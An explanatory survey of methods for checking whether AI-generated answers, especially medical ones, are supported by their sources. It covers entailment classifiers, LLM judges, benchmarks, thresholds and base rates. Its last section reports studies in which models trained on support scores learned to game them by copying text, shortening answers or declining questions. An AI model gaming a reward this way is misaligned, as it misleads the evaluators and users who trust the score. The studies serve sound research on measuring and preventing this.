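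ROC AUC, the chance that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one, measures ranking and needs no threshold. Suppose a classifier gives every supported sentence a score above 0.97 and every unsupported one a score between 0.90 and 0.95. Its AUC is a perfect 1.0, but with a threshold of 0.5 it accepts every sentence, including the unsupported ones.

Correlation can be even less useful to an evaluator, especially when each data point is a system's average. Suppose a poor classifier flags 30% of unsupported sentences and 20% of supported ones, and that 5%, 10% and 15% of the sentences from three systems are unsupported. The classifier would flag 20.5%, 21.0% and 21.5% of their sentences. These rates correlate perfectly with the true error rates, although the classifier misses 70% of the errors.

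### TRUE and LLM-AggreFact

*TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) objected to system-level correlation for this reason. It converted 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases into one format, with a source, a text and a yes-or-no label for consistency, and compared 12 metrics by ROC AUC, multiplied by 100. Averaged over nine of the datasets, a large T5 classifier trained for NLI scored 81.5, and SummaC, which compares sentence with sentence, scored 81.4. A method that writes questions about the text and looks for the answers in the source scored 80.7. No other metric scored above 72.2. Averaging the top three metrics' scores for each text raised the ROC AUC to 86.0, so their mistakes were partly different.

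Scores varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. On one set of dialogue responses, simple word overlap outscored the T5 classifier, 86.4 to 82.6, because the unsupported responses in that set shared unusually few words with their sources. The three best methods all did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens.

Honovich and colleagues also read 80 examples where the three best methods all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35 of them, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. An evaluator should therefore reread the disagreements before concluding that the classifier is wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) automates part of this work by having a language model assess each verdict in three ways to find mislabelled or ambiguous items.

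In 2024, *MiniCheck* showed that a small model, with 770 million parameters, could do this job as accurately as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. Its training examples, written by GPT-4, included realistic errors and claims that combined facts from several sentences. The comparison used a new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines existing human-labelled datasets of claims and source documents and is still the main public ranking for such checkers.

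### Small verifiers and frontier models in late 2026

LLM-AggreFact now covers 11 datasets with 29,320 test claims. A system's score is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged with equal weight, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the standings in mid-November 2026:

| System | Average | Full-length news articles | Answers to experts' questions |
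|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (combines three models) | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max (27 billion parameters) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef (27 billion) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| nimble-v4 (9 billion) | 77.8 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

Nimble and Clef are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Models of this type hold the top five places on the public leaderboard. GauntletScore, from Hobbs and Hinson's company, queries two decision models and, when needed, a general frontier model.

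On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.6 and GauntletScore scored 80.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GauntletScore's own 95% interval on the full test is about two points wide, so the ranking among the leaders means little. The frontier model was given a single prompt that Hobbs and Hinson wrote, and a better prompt might have raised its score. Still, decision models with 27 billion parameters now seem to be roughly level with frontier models on this task, and one with 9 billion is less than two points behind the leaders.

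Hobbs and Hinson cite a 2026 experiment by Onofri and Di Pietro in which a panel of ten open models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at about 1/64 of the price.

The ranking matters less to an evaluator than where the systems do badly and what kinds of errors they make. Every system in the table scores within about ten points of guessing on the answers to experts' questions, so an average of 79 doesn't indicate how well a system will do on specialist material. Systems with similar scores also make different errors. The two decision models inside GauntletScore accept about 89% of supported claims but catch only about 67% of unsupported ones. The frontier model catches more unsupported claims but also wrongly rejects more supported ones.

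A larger model is not always more accurate, either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on 156. Much of the difference arose because the larger judge answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93.

### A significant gain on a weakly validated score

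*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used an NLI score to test whether extra evidence makes summaries of clinical trials more faithful. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries. The prompts prohibited information from outside the trial record. The score came from DeBERTa-v3-small, a small general classifier, which took the record as premise and each summary sentence as hypothesis.

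The mean probability of entailment was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. Williams concludes that most of the sentences are only weakly grounded in the record. But the scores could also be low because the classifier handles paraphrases or long records badly, and only human labels can distinguish between these explanations.

One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the annotator's overall scores (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53), so the true relationship could be fairly strong or almost absent. The correlation was effectively zero (−0.058) for unsupported claims, the most common fault the annotator found.

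Williams's explanation is that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score as long as it does not contradict the record. But a sound classifier should treat such a claim as neutral, so the classifier or the set-up is a more likely cause. The premise was the whole record, and a long record may have exceeded the input limit. The annotator's scores may also have varied too little to show a correlation, since their average for unsupported claims was only 1.55.

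Another correlation appears to have the wrong sign. Summaries with higher contradiction scores got better ratings for selective reporting, where 3 means balanced. Williams takes this as evidence that contradiction scores detect one-sided summaries, but it suggests the opposite unless the analysis reversed one of the scales.

In the second half of the study, the models also received up to ten related research abstracts with each trial record. The mean entailment score rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). The p-value is so small because the study compared 1,800 pairs of summaries, enough to detect a tiny but consistent change. The gain is equivalent to one sentence in 80 going from an entailment probability of 0 to 1, or one sentence in every eight summaries if each has ten sentences.

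The test shows that the classifier's score changed, but not that the summaries became more faithful. The score's ranking accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the annotator's ranking (0.304 squared). A gain this small could come from wording slightly closer to the record's, with just as many unsupported claims. Nobody scored the new summaries by hand. Annotators could settle the question by comparing a few hundred old and new summaries without knowing which were which.

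### Answers with planted errors

Evaluators can avoid some labelling by starting from correct answers and adding errors themselves. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this with 100 questions people had typed into Google. A language model paraphrased each reference answer, then made it worse in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step moved the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second changed the year to 1781, and by the fourth the answer had the colonies gaining independence from Spain.

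A good metric should score each version lower than the one before, giving a correlation near −1 with the level of corruption. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures whether they are in the right order.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model splits the answer, NLI classifier labels the claims | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
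| The same | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Language model splits and labels (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Language model scores the whole answer | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| The same | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| The same | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods which split the answer into claims detect errors better than LLM judges. The two Llama rows support this, because the same model did better when it split the answer than when it scored it. But in the method with the best Pearson correlation, a language model also labelled the claims. The advantage therefore seems to come from splitting the answer and counting claims, and an NLI classifier can do the labelling with less compute.

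The design also favours methods that count errors. Each step adds more wrong facts, so the share of correct claims falls almost in a straight line. A judge that gave every correct answer 1 and every corrupted answer 0 would have a Pearson correlation of only −0.71, even though it would always identify which answers contained errors. Such a judge might be preferable for advice about drug doses, but the judges in the study were not this good. Prometheus, for example, often marked down correct answers and was too lenient on wrong ones.

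The experiments date from 2025, and the judges that scored whole answers were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to current frontier models.

Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes that leave an answer correct. They cite an earlier finding that empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores of AlignScore and MiniCheck, while prompted language models are less affected. They also didn't test adding true facts that the reference lacks, so a metric could get an excellent correlation in this study and still penalise every answer that is more complete than its reference.

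High agreement with people shows that the judge labels pairs well, but the evaluator may still have chosen the wrong premise. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Nine language models answered 508 questions about hospital patients, and a language model judged how much of each answer followed from a reference answer. The average ranged from 17% to 63% across systems. On this measure, the judge's kappa with two annotators was 0.79 and 0.74, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.78. Yet an automated search of the patients' records found support for 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers.

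Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025), in *FACTOID*, also planted errors, but to show that standard entailment classifiers miss them. They changed names, places, dates and numbers in news sentences, then had a language model paraphrase the results. In their main example, the retrieved document quotes President Biden ruling out sending troops to Ukraine, but the generated sentence names President Obama instead. A standard classifier labelled the pair neutral, whereas Rawte and colleagues wanted "contradictory". They trained a model that also marks the conflicting words, and they report that it improves accuracy by 40% over standard methods.

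Neutral is a defensible label for that pair, because one president saying something doesn't rule out another president saying it too. The sentence is false because of who was in office at the time, which the quoted passage does not mention. An evaluator who treats neutral as "not supported" would still catch the error. The 40% figure is hard to interpret. About 89% of the dataset's two million pairs are factually correct, so if the test set had the same balance, accepting every pair would be 89% accurate. Balanced accuracy would have been more informative.

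### Setting a threshold on local data

A threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and it may not suit a given classifier or kind of text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) illustrates that the threshold has little to do with a model's ability. On 208 scientific claims, a DeBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.90, a 3-billion-parameter verifier 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.87, with overlapping margins of error. But verifiers differed widely at their default settings. The 3-billion-parameter verifier accepted 90% of supported claims and rejected 54% of unsupported ones, while another tool accepted 50% and rejected 92%. The researchers therefore set each model's threshold to give the same catch rate before comparing how much human review each would need.

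An evaluator can set a threshold in four steps:

1. Collect answers from the system under test, and have at least two people label each sentence as supported or unsupported under a written rule.
2. Divide the sentences into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all the sentences about one patient or document together.
3. Score the tuning set and count, at several thresholds, how many unsupported sentences the check catches and how many supported ones it wrongly flags.
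4. Choose a threshold, then run the test set once to measure the error rates.

A random sample may contain too few real errors for this to work. Williams cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, an evaluator would have to label about 13,600 sentences to find 200 errors. The evaluator can instead label extra sentences with low scores, but must still label a random sample of high-scoring sentences and weight it properly, because the count would otherwise miss errors with high scores.

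The next table uses an illustrative tuning set of 200 unsupported and 800 supported sentences. Its last three columns apply the same error rates to 10,000 new sentences, of which 147 (1.47%) are hallucinations.

| Flag sentences scoring below | Errors caught | False alarms | Sentences flagged per 10,000 | Errors missed | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% | 278 | 66 | 29% |
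| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 1,103 | 29 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 30% | 3,088 | 15 | 4% |

Honovich and colleagues chose thresholds by maximising the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of sound texts left alone:

√(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

This gives 0.73, 0.85 and 0.79 for the three rows, so their rule would choose 0.5. It treats the two error rates as equally important, however rare real errors are. In practice, the number of real errors among the flags depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all sentences that are unsupported:

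share of flags that are real = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

With a threshold of 0.5, this is (0.0147 × 0.80) / (0.0147 × 0.80 + 0.9853 × 0.10), or about 0.11. A reviewer would have to check about nine flagged sentences to find one hallucination. In the tuning set, where a fifth of the sentences are unsupported, 160 of the 240 flags would be correct, or 67%. That figure greatly overstates the share of flags that would be correct in the hospital.

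The clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If the check caught major and minor ones equally often, about one flag in 21 would be a major error. Reading 1,103 sentences to find 118 errors may still be worthwhile, since the alternative is to read all 10,000. But reviewers may see so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully.

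If one sentence in ten were unsupported, 47% of the flags from the same classifier and threshold would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check bibliographic references, similarly concludes that language models are useful mainly where errors are common or where people review the flags afterwards.

The base rate also affects evaluators who only want to estimate how often a system hallucinates. At the 0.5 threshold, the check flags 11% of sentences, seven and a half times the true rate. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for this:

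estimated base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.1103 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 1.47%. But when errors are rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were really 9.5% and the evaluator assumed 10%, the estimate would fall to 0.8%, about half the true figure. A sample with 800 supported sentences only measures the false alarm rate to within about two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is almost useless. For a rate this low, people have to label a random sample of sentences.

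### A trained classifier or an LLM judge

Supporters of trained classifiers emphasise cost and control. *Provenance* (2024) uses compact open NLI models to check answers based on retrieved documents. It argues that these models run quickly and cheaply, need no fine-tuning, and produce a score that the user can threshold and trace to a specific passage. Cost matters in large projects. Labelling *FactEHR* with GPT-4o, for example, cost $10,162.72, about a cent per pair. Running a classifier locally also keeps patient data private.

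Another advantage of a classifier with fixed weights is that it gives essentially the same score each time it receives the same input. Language models are less predictable. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, five readings of each claim all agreed on only 200 of 300 claims, and reordering alone changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of claims. An evaluator comparing two systems that differ by a few points could mistake this variation for a real difference.

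Supporters of LLM judges point to texts that small classifiers handle badly, such as long clinical notes that require medical knowledge to interpret. *FactEHR* reports that RoBERTa, an older classifier, was consistently worse than GPT-4o, but gives no figures. Cahoon and colleagues argue that their study had too many responses for people to read them all, and that older automatic scores correlate poorly with human judgement. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, as the judge, so an LLM judge need not be a frontier model.

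The two sides disagree partly because they have different models in mind. The case for using an LLM judge is strong when the alternative is a 2019 classifier reading a whole discharge summary. It is much weaker when the alternative is a 2026 decision model, which is itself a language model trained to give a probability. For short claims and passages, the evidence favours the option that is cheapest to run, provided it does well on local labels. For long records and claims that depend on medical knowledge, an evaluator will probably need a larger model and should test it for leniency as well as accuracy.

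Some systems use both, sending a claim to the expensive model only when the cheap ones give low-confidence verdicts. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two decision models both labelled 20% of the claims as supported with high confidence, and 98.7% of these labels were correct. The frontier model still had to check the other 80%, so the saving was small. To save more, an evaluator would have to accept lower-confidence verdicts from the cheap models. The evaluator can use the labelled local sentences to measure how many more errors this would let through.

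## What an entailment label shows about truth

A check can match human labels perfectly and still pass false answers, because the human labels also record only whether the premise supports the answer. An entailed answer is certain to be true if three conditions hold:

- The premise is true.
- The label is right.
- The entailment is strict, meaning that the answer cannot be false if the premise is true.

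If any of these fails, the answer may be false, although it can still be true by luck.

### When one of the conditions fails

An answer can be entailed by its premise and still be wrong if the premise is false, as can happen with old medical advice. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to withhold peanuts until age three. A 2015 trial found that eating peanut foods early prevented most peanut allergies in such infants, and since 2017 US guidelines have recommended starting in the first year. If a system retrieves the 2000 advice and answers "Wait until your child is three", the correct label is "entailed" even though the answer is now wrong, so a better classifier would not help.

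A classifier that relies on shared words could wrongly label a false answer as entailed by an accurate note. For example, the note might read "The patient's father had a heart attack at 50", and the answer might be "The patient had a heart attack at 50".

Failures of the third condition are harder to notice. Suppose the source is a note that a doctor prescribed amoxicillin for a week, and the answer is that the patient took it for a week. Many annotators would accept this, because the everyday standard of entailment requires only that the answer is most likely true. But some patients stop taking antibiotics when they feel better. Small doubts also add up over a long answer. If each of ten sentences has a 95% chance of being true given its source, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

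Some inferences also depend on an unstated assumption. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films. The total of 558 minutes follows only if all three figures are for the same edition. Adding up a patient's doses from several notes involves a similar assumption, that no two notes record the same dose.

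An evaluator can set an upper limit on the share of answers labelled entailed that are false by adding the rates of three problems. Suppose 3% of these answers rest on a false premise, 5% have the wrong label and 2% involve a likely inference that happens to fail. Then at most 10% are false, since every false answer has at least one of these problems. Comparing labels with human judgements measures only the 5%. Someone has to review the sources to estimate the 3%.

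### Three labels, true and false answers

Every label can go with a true answer or a false one. The examples below use three sources:

- A current leaflet advises against giving aspirin to children under 16, because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the liver and brain.
- The 2000 advice tells parents of high-risk infants to withhold peanuts until age three.
- A short entry on isotretinoin states only that it treats severe acne.

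| Label | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Aspirin leaflet: "Don't give a ten-year-old aspirin for a fever." | 2000 advice: "High-risk infants should not eat peanuts until age three." |
| Neutral | Isotretinoin entry: "Isotretinoin can harm an unborn baby." | Isotretinoin entry: "Isotretinoin is safe in pregnancy." |
| Contradictory | 2000 advice: "High-risk infants should start peanut foods before age one, with medical advice." | Aspirin leaflet: "Aspirin is a good choice for a ten-year-old with a fever." |

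Replacing the 2000 advice with a current guideline would swap the labels on the two peanut answers, so the true one would be labeled "entailed". Correcting the source can't help with the neutral row, because the isotretinoin entry is already accurate. The entry doesn't cover pregnancy, so the classifier correctly labels both pregnancy answers neutral, although one of them could lead to serious birth defects. It could give them different labels only if the source covered pregnancy.

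### How often unsupported content is true

The share of unsupported content that is true varies widely between systems. In the BBC study from the first section, over 90% of the machine-generated hallucinations were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, got a very different result with BART, a newer summariser, on the same kind of article. They checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries, first against the article and then against Wikipedia or Google.

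| Type of detail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the details that the article did not support were true. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker" and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps a reader who does not know him. The share of true details could be slightly higher than the table shows, because Cao and colleagues counted a detail as non-factual if they could not confirm or refute it online. But names and job titles are easy for a model to reproduce correctly from its training data, so this result is weak evidence of how often unsupported drug doses or details of a patient's history would be true.

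Cao and colleagues also tried to separate true additions from false ones without searching. They compared the probability a language model assigned to each detail with and without the article. They reasoned that the article should do little to raise the probability of a false detail. A classifier using these two probabilities, and whether the detail appeared in the article, judged truth correctly 91% of the time. But about 85% of the details in their data were true, so accepting every detail would score nearly as well. Treating a detail as true only if it appeared in the article scored 81%, which is worse than accepting everything.

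In biomedicine, Bastan, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *SuMe*, asked experts to judge support and truth separately. They gave a version of SciFive the sentences leading up to the conclusion of a research abstract, and had it write a conclusion explaining how one substance affects another, such as how a protein blocks a hormone. Three biomedical experts reviewed 100 of these sentences:

- 79% described a mechanism linking the two substances.
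- 53% had support in the input.
- 58% were factually correct.
- 32% were acceptable on all three questions.

The model is obsolete, so the percentages themselves matter little now. It is tempting to read 53% and 58% as evidence that support and truth nearly coincide, but the two figures could describe largely different sentences. Bastan and colleagues do not report how many sentences were both supported and correct. At least 32 must have been, because 32 passed all three questions, and at most 53, because only 53 had support. The two extremes have very different implications:

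| Both supported and correct | Supported sentences that are correct | Unsupported sentences that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 53 of 100 | 100% | 11% |

In the first case, an evaluator can infer almost nothing about whether a sentence is correct from the fact that it is supported, while in the second, every supported sentence is correct. The published figures are consistent with both cases, so they can't be used to show whether support is a good or bad guide to truth. A table of support against correctness for the same 100 sentences would have settled the question, and evaluators who collect both judgements should publish one.

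Some of the correct but unsupported sentences may have relied on background knowledge. In a separate review of 125 examples from the dataset, experts judged that 15% of the researchers' own conclusions needed knowledge that was not in the preceding sentences.

### What a true and supported answer can leave out

An answer can harm its reader even if every sentence in it is accurate. Entailment does not measure relevance, as the vitamin C answer to a question about heart surgery showed. If a system answers by copying a retrieved leaflet on stopping smoking, the leaflet entails every sentence of the answer.

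An answer can contain only correct statements and still be dangerous because it omits a warning. For example, an answer about sertraline, an antidepressant, might explain that feeling worse in the first two weeks is common and that patients should not stop the drug suddenly. Both statements are correct, and a leaflet would support them, but the leaflet also tells patients to get help at once if they have suicidal thoughts, and the answer omits this. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, concludes that omissions are more common than false statements and clinically more dangerous. It describes a study in which models covered most of the administrative and communication points but often left out emergency referrals and warnings about unsuitable treatments. The review therefore recommends that a missing safety warning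 should cap the whole score, so that minor points cannot make up for it.

A selective answer can mislead even when it leaves out no warning. Suppose a trial finds that a drug halves the number of heart attacks, from two in 1,000 patients to one, and doubles the number of serious bleeds, from five to ten. The trial report entails "The drug halves the risk of a heart attack", but a patient who reads only that sentence will get the wrong idea about whether to take the drug. Splitting the answer into smaller claims does not help, because no part of it is false.

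Evaluators can look for missing content by having a language model check an answer against each point in a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include. This resembles K-QA's test for essential statements, with the answer as premise, and has the opposite weakness to a context check. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin for a child's ear infection instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen.

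On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, the original beat the altered version about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Chance would be 50%. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could do so, and these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. Few rubrics state the exact dose, so an answer can meet a criterion like "advises a painkiller" even if its dose is a hundred times too high.

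Farrow and colleagues then checked the claims in each answer from 380 tied pairs against web search results. This flagged the inserted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may have been correct, but an evaluator who acted on every flag would still have to review more than half of them.

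### Support from a named source, or truth

Some researchers argue that evaluators should measure only whether a source supports a sentence and leave truth to other methods. Rashkin and colleagues call this standard "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets it if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that the sentence holds "according to" the source. For example, a paragraph that says George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, since the listener can do the subtraction.

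The best argument for this standard is that readers can check it themselves. Anyone can compare the answer with the paragraph without knowing everything about George Harrison or settling disputes among experts. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures, which they do not develop. This division of work suits a hospital. Clinicians can approve a set of guidelines, and the check can then show whether the system follows them. When a guideline changes, the hospital replaces the document and reruns the check. For facts about one patient, such as the dose Mr Shah took on Tuesday, no wider evidence exists that a web search could find.

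The opposing argument is that an evaluator has to look for evidence beyond the text the system used, because people want answers that are true. A parent who asks when a baby can eat peanuts wants the right age, which may differ from what a document from 2000 recommends. Few readers keep "according to the source" in mind when they act on an answer, and many systems answer from memory and give no source at all.

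*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored biographies written by language models by the share of their atomic facts that Wikipedia supported. Even with search, PerplexityAI scored only 71.5%, compared with 58.3% for the ChatGPT of the time. When Min and colleagues reread 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, ten conflicted with the wording of a single Wikipedia sentence, often in a date or name. In another, Wikipedia contradicted itself and the false passage had misled the system. Three more were annotator mistakes.

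Later methods search the web instead of relying on one encyclopedia. SAFE runs Google searches for each fact, and VeriScore does so only for verifiable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. VeriFastScore trains one model to extract and check claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact skips some searches when the model is confident. *EAVer* (2026) trains an agent to group related claims, decide which ones need a search, and reuse the evidence it finds. Skipping a search saves money, but the verdict then rests on the model's memory, which readers cannot inspect.

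Even with a wider search, the result still depends on a premise. Min and colleagues define truth relative to a source that users trust, so FActScore, too, measures support, with Wikipedia as the premise. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that the share of supported claims in long biographies fell by about 20 points when they checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results. The ranking of the systems also changed.

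In the same study, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A rejection often meant that the search had failed to find support for a true claim. Reviewers should therefore treat "unsupported" as a reason to look further, not as a finding that the claim is false.

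The choice between the two standards should depend on the claim. Claims about what happened to a patient should be checked against the record, while general medical advice should also be checked against current evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) combines the standards by checking each claim against the source document and web results together. This accepts true background information that the document lacks. But a merged verdict doesn't show where the support came from, so a summary of a patient's notes could pass with a statement found only on the web. Giving each claim separate verdicts for the document and for wider evidence would avoid this with little extra work.

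### Training a model to score well

Developers can use the score to produce answers as well as measure them, either by training a model on the score or by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. Both methods favor any kind of text that the classifier accepts.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They rewarded the model more when an entailment classifier gave a higher probability that the article entailed the summary, and penalized it for drifting too far from the original model. The classifier accepted 63.9% of summaries before training and 94.7% after. Human raters found 27.3% fully supported before and 56.6% after. Both figures rose by about 30 points, so the improvement was real, but after training the classifier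 rejected only about one summary in 20, while raters found more than four in 10 not fully supported.

Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a name or job title. The classifier that supplied the reward had accepted most of them, so training could not remove them. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not give his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on information from its own training to fill the gap.

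Summaries also became shorter, from an average of 21.7 tokens to 17.7. The smallest model went much further and cut its summaries to half the length of the human-written ones. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases where the label changed during training, mostly to "entailed". In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". The change was mostly welcome in these news summaries, which raters found more concise and better at covering the important points, but in a medical answer the model could drop a detail as important as the dose.

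A more recent study found a more serious failure. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported. Sentences that the model Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. The reward can therefore rise without any improvement in the model's own writing:

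reward = support rate of own sentences + share copied × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

If 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 95% of those it copies are supported, its reward is 0.86 when it copies 40% of its sentences and 0.92 when it copies 80%. The next table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned to do. "Exact match" measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

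| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Average words | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

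An evaluator who saw only the second column would choose the model that copies fragments of about 14 words. Each penalty blocked one shortcut and encouraged another. When penalized for copying, the model declined most questions and wrote empty sentences more often, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

Pham and colleagues propose giving credit only to sentences that the model has not copied, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. Training compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so an empty sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences. In a blind check of one model, people judged 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training,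 compared with 33.2% before. However, the trained models declined fewer questions, and they answered some that the passages did not answer, when declining would have been better. The method also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing.

Rewards based on wider evidence have not clearly done better. Amatya and colleagues retrained one 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods for improving factuality and found almost no significant gain over the untrained model. One method had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were a sentence or less, averaging 0.4 supported claims. Another rewarded true claims that had nothing to do with the request. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, but 36% of that model's biographies contained such claims, which is at the low end for the methods that gave long answers, so the model may not have learned to exploit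 the reward. The training runs were shorter than in the original papers, so the methods might do better at full scale.

Rewarding completeness creates pressure in the other direction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained to satisfy incomplete rubrics wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) balances the two pressures for notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. Its reward combines precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails, with recall, the share of reference claims that the note entails:

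reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A very short note with perfect precision and a recall of 0.2 scores 3.3 out of 10, and an optional rule reduces any score below 6 to zero. This scoring discourages short notes but not copying, and it depends on a reference that includes the important warnings.

Selecting answers by their entailment scores carries a similar risk, even when no training is involved. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) searches for an answer whose sentences have strong entailment scores against the retrieved evidence, and heavily penalizes contradictions. Trying more candidates makes it more likely that the system will find one the classifier wrongly accepts. If the classifier passes 5% of false answers and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten false candidates passes is about 40%.

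A score used for training or selection is therefore weak evidence about the resulting answers. Pham and colleagues judged their results with a model from a different family that was not used in training, and also tracked copying, length and refusals. An evaluator can do the same, and also have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, where the errors that the classifier misses will be concentrated.
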